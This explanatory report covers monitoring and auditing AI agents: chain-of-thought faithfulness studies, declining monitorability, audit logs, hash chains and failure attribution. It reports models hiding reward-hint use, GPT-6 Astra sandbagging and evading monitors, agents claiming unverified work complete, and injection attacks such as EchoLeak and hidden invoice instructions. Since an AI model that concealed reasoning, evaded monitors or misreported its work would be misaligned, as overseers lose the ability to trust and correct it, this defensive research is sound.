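Researchers start with a multiple-choice question that the model answers with, say, B. They ask it again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness score is 25%. Some answers would have changed without the hint, so a careful test also measures how often that happens.

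In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that would earn a reward. The model learned to use the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

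So if an agent's reasoning doesn't mention an instruction hidden in an invoice, the operator has only weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. It may still have caused the email. A mention is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the agent would have acted differently without the instruction.

Both of those models are now old, and later work gives no single figure to replace theirs. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended faithfulness tests to open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, because earlier studies had concentrated on closed models or on one open-weight family. It also cites a finding that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, so operators shouldn't treat length as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

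*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used a different test on 16 models, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences changed the answer when removed. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, depended more on their written reasoning.

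That study used two simple kinds of task, judging whether a text is positive or negative and solving school-level maths problems. A capable model can judge a text's tone without written reasoning, so removing a reasoning step should rarely change its answer. A low score shows that the answer did not depend on the written step, but the step might still accurately describe why the model gave that answer.

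Developers' own tests have produced mixed results. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, though less in the more powerful ones, while OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that faithfulness has fallen in some scenarios. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be compared directly.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

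The strongest objection to the hint experiments is that they made it too easy for a model to use a hint without mentioning it. A model needs no written reasoning to follow a remark that the answer is C. But some tasks take more steps than a model can complete in one pass through its layers. It then has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which lets others read them too.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They repeated earlier experiments but made the bad behaviour harder, so that the models had to work through several steps to do it. The models then exposed those steps in their reasoning, and could learn to obscure their intentions only with substantial help. Researchers at METR reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*,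 after making the hints more complex.

This should help operators detect elaborate misconduct, such as an agent planning an intrusion over hundreds of steps. It helps the wholesaler less, because an agent can accept a wrong price with hardly any reasoning. Many ordinary faults are this simple, and the argument does not imply that their causes will appear in the text.

Emmons and colleagues also argue that when a system watches agents to prevent serious harm, the agents' reasoning should be judged by its *monitorability* rather than its faithfulness. Reasoning is monitorable if someone who reads it can detect the behaviour in time. Suppose the agent writes that it will accept €1,240 to keep the supplier happy, when a sentence hidden in the invoice caused the decision. The reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor that reads it can still block the email. An engineer who used the same reasoning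 to find and remove the cause would look in the wrong place.

A monitor can also miss a problem when the agent's reasoning is faithful. The monitor, usually another language model, may be too weak to recognise the problem or may be misled by a plausible justification. Davies and Bearman therefore treat faithfulness and detection as separate conditions in a chain of five. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, it must be readable, and it must be faithful. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and must do so better than it could from the agent's actions alone. The invoice example suggests that requiring faithfulness is too strict, since a monitor can sometimes succeed without it.

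Reading an agent's reasoning would add little to a check that a simple program can do, such as comparing the price in an outgoing email with the purchase order. To measure what the reasoning adds, developers compare a monitor given only the agent's actions, one given only its reasoning, and one given both.

### Why monitorability can decline

Training can make an agent's written reasoning useless as evidence of why it acted. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader reads the reasoning and deducts points for any mention of cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating without mentioning it. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising such content pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

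One precaution is to hide the reasoning from the grader and score only the answer and the actions. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI advised developers against putting strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer can also change the reasoning.

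OpenAI had good reason to protect this text. Gizmodo notes that several of its researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI says such monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

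A model that writes less gives a monitor less to read, but this doesn't fully explain the decline. The Stack quotes the model's system card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman also quote OpenAI's finding that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". This weakens the argument from necessity, since models may no longer need to write down their reasoning for tasks that once required it.

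These results show what the model can do when told to hide, not what it tends to do. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It also found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside apparently unrelated text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, such as reading activations.

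Astra's design may be part of the cause. Media reports suggested that it uses a *looped transformer*, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning before writing anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might adopt the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

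Other developers have reported smaller changes. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than the company's past models, but found its reasoning legible and saw no spontaneous attempt by the model to obscure it. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview. Davies and Bearman, who collected these findings, note that most of the evidence comes from the developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

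### Asking for an explanation afterwards

Some operators add a language model to explain an agent's actions in plain English. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this on an agent that tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation. The agent was a statistical program, not a language model, and it kept an explicit estimate of demand, so the researchers could check each explanation against that estimate.

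At every step, the explainer received the agent's previous and current estimates, the latest demand reading, the forecast and the chosen action. It then wrote one sentence explaining the action. The researchers tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini in this role.

For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts to each demand reading, which shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations identified a problem. At the last of these steps, GPT-4o accurately reported the false numbers it had received and described the agent's action as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

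The test used only one size of error, so it doesn't show whether the explainers would miss larger ones. The false readings were off by only about one and a half times the agent's normal error, and the researchers did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected them. They also prompted the explainer to avoid the maths.

The researchers also picked cases where the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction even though its planner had a better option. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 such actions (80%), and Gemini justified 19 of 20 (95%). For example, they described the mistakes as prudent cost control or an effort to smooth demand. The samples are too small to show that one model was worse than another.

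The prompt probably contributed to this result, because asking why the agent had chosen the action implied that there was a good reason. Raval and colleagues did not test a neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the data. They also could not document how they had selected the 20 cases. The explainers, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

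The wording of the question matters to the wholesaler too, because asking the agent why it accepted €1,240 invites it to justify the decision. The clerk can instead give it a fact to check by asking whether the price matches the purchase order.

Explanations can still be useful if the operator tests them. Davies and Bearman cite Mayne and colleagues, who evaluated 18 leading models and argue that a model's explanations of itself help predict its behaviour. If the wholesaler's agent attributes its decision to a line in the invoice, an engineer can run the task many times in a test environment, with and without that line, and compare how often the agent accepts the higher price.

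## What must be logged before an agent's actions can be checked?

An engineer can rerun the wholesaler's task with and without a suspicious line only if someone kept the original invoice text, prompt and tool results. Simpler questions, such as whether a clerk approved the email to the supplier before the agent sent it, also depend on records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, call an agent system *auditable* if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reconstruct what it did, check that against a rule, and assign responsibility. Most agents keep some kind of log, but even a log with thousands of entries can lack the one an auditor needs.

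### What a usable record holds

No standard prescribes every field in the table, but an operator who leaves one out may lose the answer to the question beside it.

| Field | Example from the wholesaler | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run number, step number and time | Run 812, step 3, 10:02:14 | Which events belong together, and in what order did they happen? |
| Versions of the model, harness, tools and rules | The exact model version and the current email tool | Which agent acted, and is it the one the operator tested? |
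| Full input to each model call | System prompt, memory notes, invoice text, order details | What information did the model have? |
| Reasoning text, marked as raw or summarised | A remark that the purchase order is probably out of date | What reason did the model give? |
| Tool call with all its arguments | Recipient, text and attachments of the email | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Result of the call | The mail server's acceptance or an error | Did the action take place? |
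| Approvals | The clerk's account, the exact email and the time | Did a person agree to this action beforehand? |
| Blocked attempts and retries | An earlier draft that the harness refused to send | Did the agent get round a refusal? |
| Delegations | The purchasing agent that passed on the invoice | Who started the task, and which agents handled it? |
| Authority used | The permission that let the agent send email | Was the agent allowed to do this at that moment? |

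The log must include the result of each tool call because a request doesn't prove that the action happened. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents, with 20,577 tool executions in total. Of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested, 40 never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would have shown all 40 as made.

An agent's statement that it has finished is even weaker evidence. Agents in these sessions marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, 186 of them (57.8%) with no test or similar check in between. The share is approximate because an automatic classifier identified the checks, and some of the unchecked work was presumably fine.

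The log needs to show whether an approval could have stopped the action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) separates such approvals from cases where the approval system was notified only afterwards. If the wholesaler's log held just "approved: yes", an auditor could not tell whether the email was held until the clerk approved it.

When one agent hands work to another, their logs need a shared identifier, because timing doesn't reliably show which sessions are connected. Khan and Kumar K S traced shared files between sessions and linked 24 pairs. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of those pairs, since the median gap before a session reused another's work was 8.8 days. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that each request carry an identifier from the user to the agent and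 on to any outside service. Each participant would add itself to the chain of delegation, and none could remove or reorder earlier entries.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated rule, *r* is the person or component responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. Each part of the verdict needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

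*Action recoverability* is measured by the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of required fields preserved for each action. A log that records every database query but omits the arguments scores well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

*Lifecycle coverage* concerns what happened around the action. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell this run from one in which nothing went wrong or one in which the agent evaded the check.

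*Policy checkability* is the ability to determine mechanically from the record whether the agent followed a rule. *Responsibility attribution* requires a record of the whole chain of delegation. If agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party tool, a log that names only B doesn't show that the task came from A. *Evidence integrity* is how well the record is protected against undetected changes. Nian and colleagues grade it in four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed.

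A system counts as auditable if it meets the minimum score the operator sets for each dimension. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high to set these minimums, so two operators could disagree about whether the same agent is auditable.

One proposition deals with missing fields. Let π be a rule, *F* the set of fields needed to decide it, and *L* the record. If some field in *F* is missing from every step that could have supplied it, then

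π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means "undecidable". Suppose the wholesaler requires a clerk's approval before any email that accepts a price above the purchase order, and the harness logs each email and each approval but not what the emails contain. When an auditor finds an email without an approval, nothing in the log shows whether it needed one. Ten thousand such entries help no more than ten, and the same gap defeats every other rule about the content of emails.

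Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result. It is also slightly too strict for rules with a condition. An email that the clerk approved complies with the wholesaler's rule whatever price it contained, so the missing field matters only for unapproved emails. The framework covers only rules that a program can check. It excludes "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer", because checking that rule takes judgement about what the text reveals.

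The evidence that existing agents fall short is indirect. A scan of the source code of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings, of which 269 were critical and 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues reason that software with such flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not measure logging. Only 134 of the findings were in its highest confidence tier, and at least one of the projects, MLAgentBench, is a research benchmark, not a product.

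Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log written by the agent's own runtime. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit to the remaining one.

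Better records need not slow an agent down noticeably. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, applies the operator's rules, holds some calls for human approval and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which component made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

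They also tested whether an auditor can work out which agent did what after the logs are lost. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that only the holder of a key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, accuracy fell to 21.5–24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods they tested.

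The method still gets most of the attribution wrong, and it cannot establish whether anyone broke a rule. It also has to be in place before the run, because it alters the probabilities of the model's next tokens. An operator using a closed model would normally need the developer's help. All three tools come from the same research group, which has not yet carried out a complete audit of a single working system.

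### Testing the claim that a person approves every email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the framework to the general statements operators often make about their agents. An auditor can check such a statement only if someone has first specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so an auditor can't check it, whatever the logs contain.

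In Zhao's example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to the claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a *grant*, a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues for a named recipient and attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

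Three logs bear on the claim. The agent writes its own, the authorisation server records the grants, and the mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm, with a fingerprint of each attachment. The decision rule has three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one email covered by the claim violated the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the relevant period.
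- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every email covered by the claim, and each one complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao then works through four emails.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved that grant for this recipient and attachment | Delivered four seconds after the approval; recipient and attachment match | Complied |
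| tx-23 | Contains a confirmation from the agent's chat window but no grant | Complete for the period; no grant covers the email | Delivered to an outside address | Violated |
| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks the identifier linking it to other logs | Lost for that hour in a storage migration | Holds no information on grants | Undecidable |
| An email missing from the agent's log | Has no entry, although the log's signature is valid | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

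Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. Someone clicked a confirmation in the chat window, so a person may well have approved the email in the ordinary sense. But P-7 requires a grant, and the verdict applies to the claim as Zhao rewrote it. The firm could adopt a policy that accepts chat confirmations, but its only evidence of approval would then come from the software being audited.

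The auditor has no evidence of a grant for tx-31, but one may have been recorded in the log that the firm lost. Reporting a violation would assume that a missing record means there was no approval. The auditor also can't decide about the last email, because a person might have sent it from the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have determined whether the agent sent this one.

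Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Even if tx-23 had complied, the claim would have lacked support until someone matched every delivery in March to a grant. The agent's settings would not have helped, because they could show that the firm had switched on an approval step but not what the agent sent.

Zhao proves that the agent's own log can never support such a claim when the agent could have left out a violation. In one version of March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with grants. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant and does not log it. The agent's log is identical in both, so anyone who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". The gateway's log distinguishes the two cases because it contains *c* in the second.

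The proof assumes that the gateway and the authorisation server record accurately and that the agent's side cannot alter their logs. Zhao constructed the emails for teaching and has not tested how well auditors apply the method to real records.

### What a hash chain can and cannot show

The agent's log in this example carried a valid signature and was also hash-chained, yet it listed three of the four emails that the gateway had delivered. A *hash function*, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good one, such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one. In a *hash chain*, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

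hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Suppose the wholesaler's log has three entries. In e₁ the agent looks up the order and finds €1,140, in e₂ the clerk refuses to accept a higher price, and in e₃ the agent emails the supplier to accept €1,240 anyway. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the harness computes

h₁ = H(h₀, e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

If someone later changes "refused" to "approved" in e₂, an auditor who recomputes the second line will get a value that doesn't match the stored h₂. If the person who made the edit also replaces h₂ with the new value, the third line will no longer give h₃. The chain therefore exposes any edit by someone who cannot recompute every hash from the edited entry onward.

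The log's owner can do that. Recomputing h₂ and h₃ takes a fraction of a second, and the rebuilt chain is consistent. The owner could also delete e₂ and chain e₃ directly to e₁. A signature does not prevent this if the owner holds the signing key.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, describes the usual remedy. A party outside the operator's control periodically stores a *checkpoint*, which consists of the number of entries and the latest hash. If that party has stored "3" and h₃, the edited chain's final hash won't match, and the shortened chain will have too few entries. A checkpoint protects only entries that existed when it was stored, so with hourly checkpoints the operator has up to an hour to rewrite the newest ones.

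A checkpoint cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the harness never records the clerk's refusal, the chain contains e₁ and e₃ from the start and every hash is correct. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the coding agent aider and making it falsify its log as it ran. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, 14 in which aider left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

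They also found a gap that nobody had planted in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it left replies out of the logs for this or one other reason, and the logs still looked complete.

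Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the originals.

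A second record, written by something other than the harness, was far more effective. One recorder, placed between the harness and the model, stored every request and reply. Another, in the environment, logged each program started and each file changed. A script then checked this second record against the harness's log for events the log omitted and for entries that appeared only in the log, which had been invented or altered.

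The strictest test used comparison rules fixed before the runs. The script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the record of messages to the model contained the same false result. But the environment recorder had stored the program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed all 11 false results.

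These runs lasted at most seven minutes each and used five coding harnesses, so the method may work less well on long or varied tasks. It also can't fully check the last tool result of a run. The model never receives that result, so the ledger holds only its exit code, and a harness could alter the rest undetected.

The wholesaler's mail server and database logs already form part of such a ledger, provided the agent cannot edit them. But the wholesaler controls these logs, so a supplier in a dispute might not trust them. The developer of a closed model is better placed to act as an outside witness, since it receives every request. Dai and colleagues retrieved the developer's stored copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and each was identical to the copy in their ledger.

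### Personal data, secrets and storage

A full record of an agent's inputs also contains other people's information. The wholesaler's record would include names, email addresses and bank details from every invoice the agent read. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold, but they do not work out how to reconcile the two.

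Logs also record passwords and access keys. Among 102,233 raw records from coding agents, Khan and Kumar K S found 1,326 with strings that looked like credentials, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Many may have been harmless, but the researchers had high confidence in 208 matches, which came from five distinct keys. Anyone who reads a log containing a working key gets the access that key provides.

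One way to keep sensitive data out of a log is to store hashes instead. Kuan's package hashes the arguments of each tool call and keeps a summary, from which it removes text that matches common formats for secrets and personal data. It could miss secrets in an unusual format.

Whether a hash is enough depends on the rule. In Zhao's example, it works for attachments because the auditor only needs to know whether the document in the grant is the one the gateway delivered. It fails for the wholesaler's rule on prices because nobody can tell from two hashes which price is higher. A hash may also fail to keep a price secret, since anyone can hash every plausible amount and look for a match. Combining the price with a random secret value before hashing prevents this.

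An operator can instead keep the full text in a separate store with tighter access and a deletion date, and put only its hash in the chain. Deleting the text leaves the chain intact, but an auditor can no longer check rules that depend on the content. The operator therefore has to estimate how long disputes will take before choosing the deletion date.

Storage itself is a relatively small burden. Khan and Kumar K S built a hash-chained ledger that held no message content and took up 20% of the space of the raw transcripts. A ledger that keeps content is larger. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked. In practice it used 2.78 times, because two harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step and the researchers kept every version.

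More often, records disappear because software discards them. Some monitoring tools reload only the last 2 mebibytes of a session or the last 24 hours. In the 45 coding sessions, 48.1% of the transcript data lay beyond the size limit, and 19 ran for more than a day.

A developer may delete its copies of the model calls, so an operator that wants to rely on them should agree on a retention period in its contract or retrieve the copies soon after each important run. The operator also has to log the developer's identifier for each call, since Dai and colleagues needed those identifiers to request the copies.

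### What the NIST, IETF and OWASP texts require

The only finished document among these is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, which the software security nonprofit OWASP published in December 2025. Zhao notes that its entry on tool misuse recommends that operators log the arguments that determine a tool call's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant drafts for comment. NIST AI 300-1, from July 2026, covers documentation only for datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. It has no field for an approval step or a rule on what an agent may do. NIST AI 200-2, from August, is about evaluating AI systems, and Zhao cites it mainly for its warning that benchmarks often measure stand-ins for what people want to know.

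NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), posted on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include recording an agent's actions in a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter. NIST accepts that existing technology does not fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* describes the agency as still looking for baseline requirements.

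The most detailed proposals come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In July 2026, engineers from companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI published the latest version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft on how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, and in September it became *AI Identity Management System*, or AIMS. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

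AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records. According to API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, these must include the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the resource it used, the access decision and a linking identifier. Under the AIMS draft, a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation until the system ties it to a grant. Zhao relied on this distinction for tx-23.

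But Zhao points out that the draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not its arguments. A firm could log everything on the list and still have no record of where its agent sent a document. To address this, Zhao proposes that each approval specify the exact arguments it covers, and that each deployment name a second log writer, such as a mail gateway, for every kind of consequential action.

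Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft goes further than AIMS. It has the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, and it keeps the store of records separate from the agent. It defines four types of record: interactions with people, actions, delegations, and changes in what the agent may do. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with mandatory fields and hash chaining.

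Both drafts are proposals by individuals, and such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Sharif's was set to expire on 29 September 2026, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's on 19 November. The IETF also held a preliminary session on tracing agents' delegations and interactions at its 127th meeting in San Francisco. After that meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what these identifiers would mean for the people agents act for.

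## Can the cause of a failure be found from the records?

A complete log shows what an agent did and in what order, but not which event made the run go wrong. An investigator has to list the possible causes and then find evidence that distinguishes between them.

### Sorting the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors from accident investigation. In aviation, investigators trace a crash from the pilot's mistake back through the conditions of the flight and the quality of supervision to the airline's own practices. For agents, the cognitive error is the cause nearest the harm, and the framework classifies it by which of four stages it occurs in. The wholesaler's agent might overlook the price on the order (observation), read both prices but mistake the difference for a delivery charge (understanding), recognise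 the overcharge but accept it anyway (decision-making), or decide to query it but send the wrong draft (action execution). These terms describe faults in an agent's visible behaviour and don't imply that it thinks as a person does.

Cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so investigators need to identify those factors as well as the error. The table applies the framework to the wholesaler's email.

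| Possible cause | Category | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded agreeable replies | System | The developer's training records and change log |
| The harness cut off the end of the order | System | The database's full result beside the text the model received |
| The database was unavailable | Contextual | Error codes and the state of the database at the time |
| The invoice contained a hidden instruction | Contextual | The full invoice text the model received |
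| The agent took the €100 for a delivery charge | Cognitive | The reasoning text and the draft email |

Several rows may be true at once, and each suggests a different correction. With a closed model, only the developer has the training records.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant in 2025, to show how much an outsider can miss. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public documents establish that Copilot's filters failed to stop the email or the leak, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of untrusted text might fix the first fault but not the second. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders would need the logs, the model's reasoning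 and a record of the fix to judge whether it removed the cause.

The framework produces hypotheses but has no rule for weighing them. The paper works through only this one case in detail and doesn't test whether two investigators would classify the same incident the same way. The evidence may also be gone by the time anyone asks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept most inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it kept none.

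### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Reading a long log takes hours, so researchers have tried using a language model to do it. In *automated failure attribution*, the model receives the log of a failed run and tries to identify the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task for systems in which several agents work together.

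Let Z(τ) equal 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, keep every earlier step and let the later ones adjust, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is *decisive* if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause.

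Suppose the wholesaler used one agent to look up orders and another to write emails. The first retrieves the wrong order, which is for €1,240, and the second accepts the price without noticing that the order number doesn't match the invoice. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the email, so both are decisive, and the rule assigns the failure to the lookup agent. But that is a poor guide to what to fix, because a check by the email agent would catch this bad lookup and others like it.

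The definition also has a looser part, under which the steps after the correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this could make a harmless slip at step 2 count as decisive, because correcting every later step would also remove an unrelated blunder at step 8. An agent that actually continued from a corrected step 2 might still make that blunder.

Three experts applied the definition by reading the logs of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. They spent about 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels before discussing them, so the benchmark's correct answers are partly matters of judgement.

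Zhang and colleagues then gave the same logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The table averages their results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Choose the half containing the mistake, then halve again | 40.5% | 13.6% |
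| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's abstract reports best scores of 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step. These scores come from different methods, and the second is barely better than guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no faulty steps.

Partial answers can still save work. On the logs of Magentic-One, a system of five agents designed by hand, the model that read the whole log picked a step within five of the correct one 43% of the time. Asking first which agent was at fault, and then searching only that agent's steps, raised exact accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading of the whole log. The methods were better at finding patterns across runs than at diagnosing single runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's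 web-browsing agent as the agent most often at fault, so an engineer would know where to start.

GPT-4o and the two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are old, so their scores are a starting point and only weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

Work in 2026 has improved the labels. *ReCast* (2026) uses a benchmark called Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. To build it, researchers inserted an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. But inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. The benchmark also excludes failures caused by impossible tasks, because an agent had already completed every task in it.

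Larger collections of labelled failures also make it practical to train a model to find the cause. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, which was made by training a general model with 8 billion parameters on 2,500 labelled failures to identify the decisive step and explain its choice. An operator could run a model of that size on its own machines, so confidential logs would not have to leave the company.

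### Running the agent again

When a model or an expert names a step as the cause of a failure, that is still only a hypothesis. Investigators can test it by changing that step and running the agent again, which they call a *counterfactual rerun*. A *replay* tries to reproduce the original run without changing anything. According to Ezell and colleagues, both require the exact versions of the model and harness, the same runtime environment, access to the model, and settings such as the temperature and the random seed.

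The last two settings govern the part that chance plays in the model's output. Software converts the model's score *z*ᵢ for each possible next token *i* into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

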